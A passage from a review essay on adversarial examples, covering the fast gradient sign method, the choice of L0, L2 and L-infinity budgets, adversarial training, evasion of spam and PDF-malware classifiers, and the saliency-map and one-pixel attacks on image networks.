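which raises the approximate loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. With a gradient of (3, 4) and a budget of 0.1, the L-infinity step is (0.1, 0.1) and gains 0.7, while the L2 step is (0.06, 0.08) and gains 0.5. In both cases the gain per unit of budget is the gradient's dual norm, a rule that *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019) states for norms in general.

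The dual of the L1 norm is L-infinity, so an L1 attacker would put the whole perturbation into the most sensitive pixel if pixel values had no limits. Because they do, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a study of networks that choose actions, pushes the most sensitive input to its minimum or maximum, then moves on to the next most sensitive, and continues until it has used up the perturbation budget.

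Speed explains why the sign method replaced L-BFGS, but not why the maximum norm replaced L2, because the L2 step also needs only one gradient.

### How small changes add up

If a linear classifier for MNIST digits has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and the budget is ε = 0.1, each pixel can move the score by up to 0.005. The sign step makes all 784 contributions point the same way, so the score moves by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the attacker instead changes every pixel by 0.1 but picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change is √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The sign step therefore has 28 times the typical effect of a random perturbation that is equally large in every norm.

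Goodfellow and colleagues emphasised that the change in the score can grow in proportion to n while the maximum norm of the perturbation stays fixed. But the L2 length grows in proportion to √n, because the corner of the box is ε√n from the original image. The table compares the MNIST example with an image that has 100 times as many pixels, with the weights kept the same size.

| | 784 pixels | 78,400 pixels |
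|---|---|---|
| Change in score from the sign step, ε = 0.1 | 3.92 | 392 |
| L2 length of that step | 2.8 | 28 |
| Largest change in score at a fixed L2 length of 2.8 | 3.92 | 39.2 |
| Typical change from random signs, ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

If the L2 length is fixed, the largest change grows only as √n. The remaining factor of √n arises because an L-infinity bound lets the perturbation's L2 length grow with n. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) notes that for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity budget of 3/255 already permits an L2 length of roughly 5.

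A large change in the score changes the label only if it exceeds the score's distance from zero, and that distance may also grow with n. Suppose someone enlarges every image tenfold in each direction, so that each pixel becomes a block of 100 identical pixels, and gives every copy the weight of the original. The largest change an attacker can cause rises by a factor of 100, but so does w · x for every image. If the constant term in the score grows by the same factor, the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. Tiny changes can therefore add up, as in the third premise, but how easily they fool the classifier depends on how ε‖w‖₁ compares with the scores of ordinary images.

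### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several kinds of model. The table gives the share of altered test images each model misclassified and its average confidence in the wrong labels, where they reported it.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
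| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the CIFAR-10 budget is not on the 0-to-1 scale.

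Goodfellow's group took the success of such a crude method as evidence for the linear explanation. The radial basis function network supports this explanation to some extent. It is far from linear, because its scores fall off with distance from a stored centre. It still made many mistakes on altered digits, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits. The group also tracked the scores of one maxout network as ε increased in the sign direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets.

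Linearity might also explain why different models make the same mistakes, if they all resemble one linear classifier learned from the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax model and a radial basis function network on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. The softmax model chose the same label as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and the radial basis function network did so in 54.3%. They acknowledged that linearity left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

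Like Szegedy and colleagues, they hoped that adversarial examples would improve training, and the fast method made this affordable. Their training objective gave equal weight to each original image and its altered copy:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL), y).

Because θ changes at every step, the altered copies always target the current model. Training with these copies at ε = 0.25 lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged 0.782% error, compared with 1.14% for the enlarged network without adversarial training. The error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

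Random noise did not work as a substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Networks trained on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25 misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, and those trained with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. On average, a random perturbation does not change a linear score, so it rarely produces a difficult training example.

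The paper also compared training on the sign step with training on a scaled gradient, which is the L2 direction. In theory the scaled gradient had an advantage, because training can take into account how it will react to a change in the parameters. Training cannot do this for the sign step, since the sign function's derivative is either zero or undefined. In practice, however, the sign step reduced the error on ordinary digits more. This result favoured the maximum norm as a training aid but did not show whether it describes an attacker well.

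For logistic regression with labels y of 1 and −1, no approximation is necessary. The worst perturbation lowers y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

The printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would make the attack reduce the loss for one of the two classes. The corrected version resembles L1 weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. But its penalty is inside the logarithm and fades once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, while the ordinary L1 penalty never fades. Even an L1 decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training worked well with an ε a hundred times as large.

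### Where the budgets came from

The ImageNet budget roughly matched the sensor argument. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. They equated this value with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. One brightness level is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.007 is closer to one level on the wider scale.

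Even so, an 8-bit image file can store a change of one whole level. If every change were smaller than half a level, saving the altered image would round each pixel back to its original value, and the classifier would never receive the attack. The file's limited precision supports the view that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than one level, but an attacker who has to deliver an ordinary image file cannot keep every change that small.

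There is also some doubt about whether a classifier should ignore such perturbations. If a scene becomes brighter everywhere by less than one level, some pixels that were close to the next level will reach it, so the average of many pixels can show a difference that no single pixel records reliably. It is reasonable for a classifier to use this average if the difference really correlates with the class. The argument for ignoring such perturbations therefore depends heavily on the condition that the classes be well separated.

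The sensor argument doesn't apply to MNIST, where a budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, a change any sensor would record. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget in a footnote. They argued that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate values within a range of width 0.5, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Fawzi and colleagues wrote that precision determined the budget "in theory" but that the budget was larger in practice.

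The footnote's reasoning is sound for pixels that are black or white. After a change of at most 0.25, a black pixel is still below 0.5 and a white one above it, so rounding every pixel recovers the original digit exactly. This argument depends on how MNIST images look, so it can't provide a budget for photographs, which have many intermediate values. The paper's two best-known budgets therefore have different justifications, although they use the same norm.

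### Critics of the linear explanation

A linear classifier can be accurate without being easy to fool, so linearity alone cannot be the cause. For example, suppose that in a set of two-pixel images the first pixel is 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other, while the second is always 0.5. A classifier with the score x₁ − 0.5 labels them all correctly, and an attacker has to change the first pixel by 0.3 to reach the boundary. The score x₁ + 5x₂ − 3 has the same values on these images, so it is just as accurate, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing each pixel by 0.05. This is because it gives five times as much weight to the second pixel, which carries no information about the class.

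Tanay and Griffin developed this kind of objection in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). In their account, a linear classifier becomes fragile when its boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. The tilt brings the boundary close to the data without reducing accuracy. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), Tanay and Griffin noted that adversarial examples challenge the common belief that models that generalise well also resist small perturbations. Weight decay should help, since it discourages large weights on pixels that do not improve the classification.

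Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tested this on the same task of telling 3s from 7s. They started the weights at the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with strong L2 weight decay. At ε = 0.25, the error rate under the sign attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. In models trained from random weights, also with about 4% ordinary error, the attack caused 43% error with L1 decay and 64% with L2 decay. The lower error with L1 decay fits the dual-norm rule, because the sign attack shifts a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, and L1 decay penalizes ‖w‖₁ directly.

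Galloway and colleagues rejected the linearity hypothesis because of this result. It shows that two linear models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. However, an error of 59% is still worse than guessing between two classes, so the better model is hardly robust at this budget. The group also cautioned against judging a model by one such number. Extreme L1 decay could lower the error to 25%, but they doubted that the resulting model would be robust more generally.

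Galloway and colleagues considered some of their altered digits ambiguous even to people, although no pixel had changed by more than the budget of 0.25. The best perturbation against the regularised model looks like a faint average 3 on top of a 7, or the reverse. According to the 2014 footnote, people could read digits altered within this budget without difficulty. That may be less true of patterns that fool a better model than of the noisy patterns that fool a fragile one.

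In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether deep networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so they computed every point where the straight line from an image to its adversarial copy crosses between regions. If the linear explanation were literally true, the two images would lie in the same region, but the line crossed many. It also tended to cross more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio of crossings was 1.36, although the ratio was below 1 for a quarter of the images.

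Crossing many regions would matter little if the network's gradient were nearly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. They differed by more than 250% on average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that their results falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the gradient at the image accurately predicts the loss all the way to the adversarial copy. But the sign method can work without an accurate prediction, since Goodfellow and colleagues required only that the perturbation have a positive dot product with the gradient and that ε be large enough. If the loss rises three times as steeply halfway along the line as at the start, the linear prediction is badly wrong, but the attack works better than expected. The evidence is therefore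 still consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which many small effects add up along a direction that the first gradient roughly identifies.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance than ordinary networks. This finding is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear", because it means the resistant networks were more linear. A nearly linear function is robust if its slope is small compared with the margin between classes, as in the two-pixel example. Andrej Karpathy had supported the linear account in his post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, arguing that deep networks inherit the flaw from their linear building blocks. But he also argued that their flexibility offers hope of designing more resistant models.

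The dispute over linearity didn't weaken the fast gradient sign method as an attack. The argument for the maximum norm began with the premise about sensor precision, which none of these experiments addressed. The norm also gained a second justification that depended on neither linearity nor sensors.

### Comparing the norms on digits

In his Berkeley lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations of a digit, each with an L2 length of 3.96. One changed the true class, one was random noise that left the class unchanged, and one turned the digit into something that belonged to no class. Goodfellow noted that 3.96 was small compared with the usual length of 7, the maximum when each of 784 pixels can change by up to 0.25. The lecture also covered *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2016 chapter by David Warde-Farley and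 Goodfellow.

Goodfellow had already used 3.96 in a 2015 talk, to argue that an L2 ball of this radius around an image of a 3 also contains a natural 7. A perturbation of the same L2 length, spread evenly over all the pixels, changes each by 0.1414, and an L-infinity ball of that radius is too small to allow the change of class. Fawzi and colleagues called this comparison unfair to L2. By their equal-volume rule, the L-infinity radius should have been about 0.3.

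Goodfellow returned to the question two years later, using distances between real digits. The table, from his *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), shows the closest pair of digits from different classes under each norm. It leaves out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The last row compares a 4 with a noisy copy of itself.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in L0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
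| Closest in L1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest in L2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L-infinity: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and its noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The L2 distance between the original 4 and its noisy copy is 4.8, while one of the 9s is only 2.83 from another 4. An L2 budget that allows the noise would therefore also allow some 4s to become 9s. In L-infinity distance, the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original, and no two images from different classes are closer than 0.76. Goodfellow explained that an L-infinity limit stops the attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels, which is how one would erase a stroke or draw a new one.

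The noise may make L2 look slightly worse than it should. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 has an L2 length of about 4.8 when it changes all 784 pixels. If the noise had random signs, clipping it to the valid range would cancel about half the changes to pure black and white pixels, and the length would be closer to 3.4. That is still more than 2.83, so the ordering would stay the same.

The distance of 0.76 is not a safe budget either, because it measures only the gap between images in the dataset, while an attacker may use any image in the ball. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The L2 distance of 2.83 has the same weakness, so neither number marks the point where labels start to change.

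Goodfellow meant the comparison mainly as an argument against L2, since L0 and L1 might do better on examples other than uniform noise. He thought the best norm depended on the application, and that L-infinity was relevant mostly to recognising objects in images. For malware, one would look instead at changes that preserve what a program does. Tanay and Griffin had preferred L2 because L-infinity does not match how people see changes to an image. Changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the entire image by ε are equally large under L-infinity, but not to a person looking at them.

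The purpose of the budget had also changed since 2014. Under the sensor argument, perturbations had to be too small to matter. By 2018 Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the true class, because the ball was used, in what he called a toy game, to extend one image's label to as many unlabelled neighbours as possible. He called it a common misconception that perturbations should be imperceptible. In effect, he replaced the sensor argument with the reasoning in the MNIST footnote. The evidence for that reasoning also came from MNIST, where nearly binary pixels favour the maximum norm.

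### Repeating the sign step

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance. If the loss curves along the way, that gradient becomes inaccurate, which makes the method a weak test of a defence. Goodfellow later acknowledged that the adversarially trained model of 2014 resisted the kind of attack it had trained on but could be broken by attacks that used more computation, so its 17.9% error rate was too optimistic.

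Kurakin and colleagues addressed this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) by taking many small sign steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Starting from x₀ = x, the attack repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the size of a step. The clipping operation brings each pixel back to within ε of its original value and to within the valid range. With a single step of α = ε, the attack reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

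Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and two pixels both start at 0.5. If the gradient for the first pixel stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the attack clips to 0.60. If the gradient for the second pixel turns negative after two steps, the pixel goes to 0.54, 0.58 and back to 0.54. The one-step method would have moved both pixels to 0.60, even though raising the second pixel further after those two steps would lower the loss.

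The maximum norm makes this procedure especially simple because clipping treats each pixel separately. An L2 attack has to compute the length of the whole perturbation and, if it exceeds the budget, shrink every entry. This is not much harder, but the L-infinity version takes only a line or two of code. The procedure is also close to projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues later made standard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) lists the iterated sign method as the state-of-the-art attack for L-infinity, alongside Carlini and Wagner's for L2.

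Kurakin and colleagues used the method on ImageNet photographs, against the Inception v3 network. They measured budgets in brightness levels from 0 to 255, and each step of the iterated attack changed a pixel by one level. For small budgets, the iterated attack fooled the network more often than the single step did. They also printed altered images and photographed the prints with a phone, and the network still misclassified many of the photographs. The single step's perturbations survived this process better than the finer ones from the iterated attack. Researchers had used the maximum norm in 2014 to represent changes too small for a sensor to register, but by 2016 they were also using it to bound changes that a phone camera could pick up from paper.

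## Counting changed features: spam filters and saliency maps

Spam filter researchers counted an attacker's changes about ten years before anyone did so for deep image classifiers. Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on learned classifiers to work on spam from 2004 and 2005, and they object to later papers that date it from 2014. A spammer's message has to get past the filter and still sell something, and each altered word may weaken the pitch. The number of altered words therefore roughly measures how much the attack weakens the pitch.

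### The price of a changed word

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who pays for every change. If an email has features x₁ to xₙ and the spammer turns x into x′, the total cost is

W(x, x′) = W₁(x₁, x₁′) + W₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + Wₙ(xₙ, xₙ′),

where Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) is the price of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′. An unchanged feature costs nothing. The spammer gains a fixed amount if the email gets through, and so alters it only when the cheapest successful disguise costs less than that gain.

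Dalvi and colleagues set the gain at 20 and tried three sets of penalties for changing an email, using a collection with 481 spam emails. The table shows how many got past an ordinary filter and how many got past one that anticipated the spammer's best move. The ordinary filter missed 94 before any were altered.

| What the spammer can do | Price | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the prepared filter |
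|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words | 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

An email is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, one for each word in the vocabulary. When each added word costs 1, the total cost is the number of features that change, so the gain of 20 limits the spammer to about 20 added words. Dalvi and colleagues assumed both the gain and the cost per word, but the budget follows from them, since it is the value of a delivered email divided by the cost of each change. The budgets that Goodfellow and colleagues later chose for images were not derived from an attacker's gains or costs.

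The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up separate evidence from each word in an email. If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer does best by adding the words most typical of legitimate mail, strongest first. If the penalties differ, finding the disguise with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing among items with different weights and values. Dalvi and colleagues made the search manageable by rounding the evidence to whole numbers.

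They also assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, found this unrealistic and studied a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Their cost function starts from xᵃ, the email that makes the best sales pitch:

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|.

Here aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would carry a larger penalty than removing most other words. In the uniform version every aᵢ is 1, which describes a spammer who wants to add or disguise as few words as possible.

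For yes-or-no features, the uniform cost is the number of changed words, which equals the L0 distance, the L1 distance and the square of the L2 distance because every change has size 1. The L-infinity distance is 1 whether one word changes or all of them do. Researchers who worked with lists of words therefore had little reason to argue about norms. The choice matters for pixels because they can change by small amounts.

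Lowd and Meek showed that if the features of a linear classifier can take any value, the attack with the smallest total penalty changes only the feature whose weight is largest relative to the penalty for changing it. If the features are yes-or-no, each can change only once, so the attacker usually has to find a good combination of changes. Lowd and Meek also showed that with such features, even deciding whether a particular one can ever affect the classifier's answer is NP-complete.

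They got around this with an algorithm that starts from a legitimate email and lists the words in which it differs from the spam. It then tries to undo single changes or replace two changes with one, keeping each new version that the filter accepts. If all changes count equally, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. In tests with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median spam email needed 23 changes to pass a naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier. No result exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, but the median attack on the naive Bayes filter took 261,000 test messages. These figures exclude the runs in which the algorithm never found a word that mattered, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

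Counting changed words was a reasonably realistic way to measure a spammer's effort in editing text, but it did not cover other ways of evading a filter. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers began to put their messages inside attached images, where text filters could not read them.

### Deleted pixels and added keywords

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, counted deletions instead of edits, allowing up to K features of each input to become zero. They considered accidents as well as attacks. For example, a word that identifies spam in the training data may drop out of use, or a few pixels in a digital camera may die.

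Suppose a linear classifier gives an input x the score w · x and the correct label y is 1 or −1. Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ towards the right answer, so the most damaging deletion removes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + s).

Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers to make this loss small, an early case of robust optimisation. They trained each classifier to distinguish two similar MNIST digits, using 50 images of each, and then randomly deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. Their classifiers lost less accuracy than standard support vector machines (linear classifiers trained to separate the classes by a wide margin).

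Random deletion does much less harm than deliberate deletion. When 50 random pixels were missing from images of 4s and 7s, the classifiers that did best had been trained to withstand only about 25 worst-case deletions. When Globerson and Roweis displayed the 50 most damaging deletions for particular digits, a 9 looked very much like a 7. A budget of 50 pixels was therefore large enough for an attacker who chose them well to change what a person would see.

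Biggio and colleagues had left the choice of distance to the application in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, and they worked out one application in detail. They attacked detectors that look for malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords, which describe the objects inside a file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version of the file. The attacker's options were therefore

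xᵢ ≥ xᵢ⁰ for every keyword i, and |x₁ − x₁⁰| + … + |xₙ − xₙ⁰| ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ holds the keyword counts of the original file. Since counts can only rise, d_max is the number of keywords the attacker may add.

An attacker who could add keywords but not remove anything got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine with five to ten additions. Usually the best plan was to add the same keyword repeatedly until it reached its maximum count of 100. The distance here is the number of edits, so adding ten copies of one keyword gives a distance of 10, while the L0 distance would be 1.

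The same paper includes a short demonstration on MNIST, which Biggio and colleagues called a toy example. The attack turns a 3 into an image that a linear classifier labels as a 7. They again limited the sum of absolute changes, this time to 5,000 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is enough to turn about 20 black pixels white. Each unit of distance for PDF files was one more keyword to insert, but they gave no reason for the limit on the digits and did not connect it to any effort or expense.

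### The saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues described attackers of deep networks in the same way. Their taxonomy has four goals, which are to lower the network's confidence, cause any wrong label, produce some input that gets a chosen label, and make a particular input get a chosen label. In this literature, "targeted attack" usually means the last of these. Attackers range from those with full knowledge to those with only a fixed collection of input-output pairs. In between, an attacker may know the network's architecture and parameters, have data similar to the training data, or be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

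Their own attack is targeted and needs only the network's architecture and parameters. It changes as few pixels as it can, so it uses the Jacobian to find the ones that matter most. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every class j and pixel i, where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. An MNIST network has ten classes and 784 pixels, so the table has 7,840 entries. The Jacobian shows how each pixel affects each class separately, whereas the gradient of the loss has only one number per pixel.

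If the attacker wants label t, a good pixel to brighten is one that raises the output for t and lowers the outputs for the other classes. Let αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ be the pixel's effect on the target, and let βᵢ be the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all the other classes. The saliency score is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and αᵢ|βᵢ| otherwise.

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs, adding their α values and their β values before applying the test. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails alone because it slightly helps the other classes, and the second because it slightly hurts the target, but together they pass easily. The table adds a third pixel, with α = 2 and β = −3, to show how the attack chooses a pair.

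| Pixels | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| First and second | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| First and third | 7 | −2.9 | 20.3 |
| Second and third | 1.5 | −9 | 13.5 |

The attack picks the first and second pixels, although the third is the only one that passes alone. On a whole image, it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
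2. Score every pair of pixels that are still available and choose the best.
3. Add θ = +1 to both pixels. Since no pixel can exceed 1, this makes them fully white. Remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs t or the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, Υ. Otherwise return to the first step.

The attack never restores a pixel it has changed, so it may not find the smallest possible set of pixels to change. Papernot and colleagues chose θ = +1 because smaller or negative values increased the number of pixels they had to change.

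Papernot and colleagues needed pairs because they computed the Jacobian from the network's ten scores before converting them to probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so a pixel that raises one lowers the total of the others by the same amount. β would then always equal −α, and any pixel that met the first condition would also meet the second. They avoided probabilities because the conversion produces extreme derivatives, but this may not have been the better choice. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran the attack both ways on an MNIST network, using the easiest target for each image. The attack changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with the earlier scores.

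Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet network, a standard design for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the MNIST training, validation and test sets and tried to give each image each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attacks. They let the attack change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels. Because it changes two pixels at a time, this limit allows 56 steps, which change 112 pixels, or 14.29%.

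The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of the 784. Each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. Images were hardest to turn into 1s and 7s and easiest to turn into 0s, 8s and 9s, probably because an attack that can only add white cannot erase a stroke. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 altered digits to the training data, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

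These perturbations are small in L0 but large in L2 and L-infinity. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 length of 5.7, more than three times the 1.6 to 1.8 that Szegedy and colleagues had needed for networks with two hidden layers, and an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. The cap of 112 changed pixels is also large enough that the L0 ball around some digits contains real digits from other classes. In Goodfellow's later comparison, a 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels.

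### What people could still read

Papernot and colleagues checked whether people could read the altered digits. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. One group saw only original images, a second saw images in which the number of changed pixels varied, and a third saw images in which the size of the change, θ, varied.

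| Images | People | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 originals | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed, θ = +1 | 184 | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed, θ = +1 | the same 184 | not stated | 71% |
| Different values of θ | 203 | 96% | 95% |

The groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

The results suggest that people can usually read a digit after the attack, since even the larger changes within the cap lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. They are weaker evidence for setting the cap at 14.5%, which Papernot and colleagues chose because the attack's success rate hardly rose beyond it, not because people stopped recognising digits there. The study put all changes from 14.29% to 100% into one category, so its 71% figure is an average that doesn't show where between 112 and 784 changed pixels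 the digits became unreadable.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that perturbations "must remain indistinguishable to humans", but their study tested only whether people could name the digit. White specks on a black background are easy to see. A simple program could find them too, because the squared differences between neighbouring pixels were always larger in the altered images. The digits met a standard closer to that of a spammer, who does not need to hide the changes as long as readers still understand the message.

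Keeping the count low also made the digits slightly harder to read. When pixels changed by no more than 0.7, people read the digits about as well as the originals, but at θ = +1 their accuracy fell to 90%. But smaller changes require more pixels. In one of Wiyatno and Xu's variants of the attack, steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel raised the average number of changed pixels from 14.9 to 31.5 and lowered the L2 length from 3.04 to 1.71. Their informal impression was that people were less likely to notice changes smaller than 1, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed might prefer to change about twice as many pixels by a smaller amount each.

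### How the count became L0

The November 2015 version of Papernot and colleagues' paper stated the problem with an unspecified norm, reported distortion as a percentage of pixels, and never used the term L0. In the pseudocode, the attack continues while ‖δ‖ is below Υ, which they defined as a limit on the number of changed features, so in practice the norm was a count.

Other researchers classified the saliency map attack as an L0 attack. Carlini and Wagner did so in 2016, and *APE-GAN* (2017), which proposes a way to remove perturbations from images, also lists it under L0. Wiyatno and Xu explained the choice of θ = ±1 as a search for the smallest L0 norm. Carlini and Wagner also said that L0 was the main measure used to argue that defensive distillation, a defence from Papernot's group, was secure. They built a stronger L0 attack to test that defence.

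Papernot and colleagues expected a low count to help attackers with inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images. The work on spam and PDF files used the same reasoning, because each change there takes effort or risks breaking something. This reasoning doesn't apply to Papernot's digits, since someone who can edit 32 pixels of an image file can edit all 784 just as easily. A pixel count could still describe an attacker who can reach only part of an image, but Papernot and colleagues did not discuss one.

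### Why few attacks count pixels

L0 attacks are harder to compute than L2 or L-infinity attacks. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, and the network's own gradient is less helpful than it is for L-infinity attacks. The network's gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but an L0 attacker can change a few pixels all the way from black to white.

The best k pixels to change are easy to find for a linear classifier. To raise the score w · x, the attacker calculates the most each pixel can contribute, which is wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) if the weight wᵢ is positive and |wᵢ|xᵢ if it is negative, then changes the k pixels with the largest possible contributions. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the attacker may have to compare combinations. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784.

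The saliency-map attack keeps its search short for small images by looking at only two pixels at a time. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which form about 11 billion pairs, and the attack has to compare them again at every step. Even a digit has too many groups of three to search, about 80 million at the first step.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of changed pixels to one and used no gradients. They used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a pool of candidates, combines them into new ones and retains those that work better. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search started with 400 candidates, each with a pixel's two coordinates and three colour values. The attack is black-box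 because it needs only the network's output probabilities.

Changing one pixel was enough to get at least one wrong label of the attacker's choice for 68.36% of the images in a Kaggle version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The figure was 16.04% for ImageNet photographs, and the network's average confidence in the wrong label there was only 22.91%. The success rate depended heavily on the data. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists rates of 63.53% to 71.66% for three networks on the Kaggle images, but 22.60% to 35.20% on the original CIFAR-10.

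These results show that a network can fail even when the L0 distance is extremely small, but a bright dot on a plain background can be obvious. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) addresses this by allowing changes to five pixels and favouring small changes to each. The average change was 19.39 brightness levels out of 255 per colour channel, and the altered pixels were often less noticeable than the single pixel changed in the earlier attack. This approach increased the L0 distance and added a second measure of size alongside the pixel count.

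*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network may be vulnerable to one-pixel changes but not to the usual faint changes across the whole image, or the reverse.

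## Carlini and Wagner's attacks under three norms

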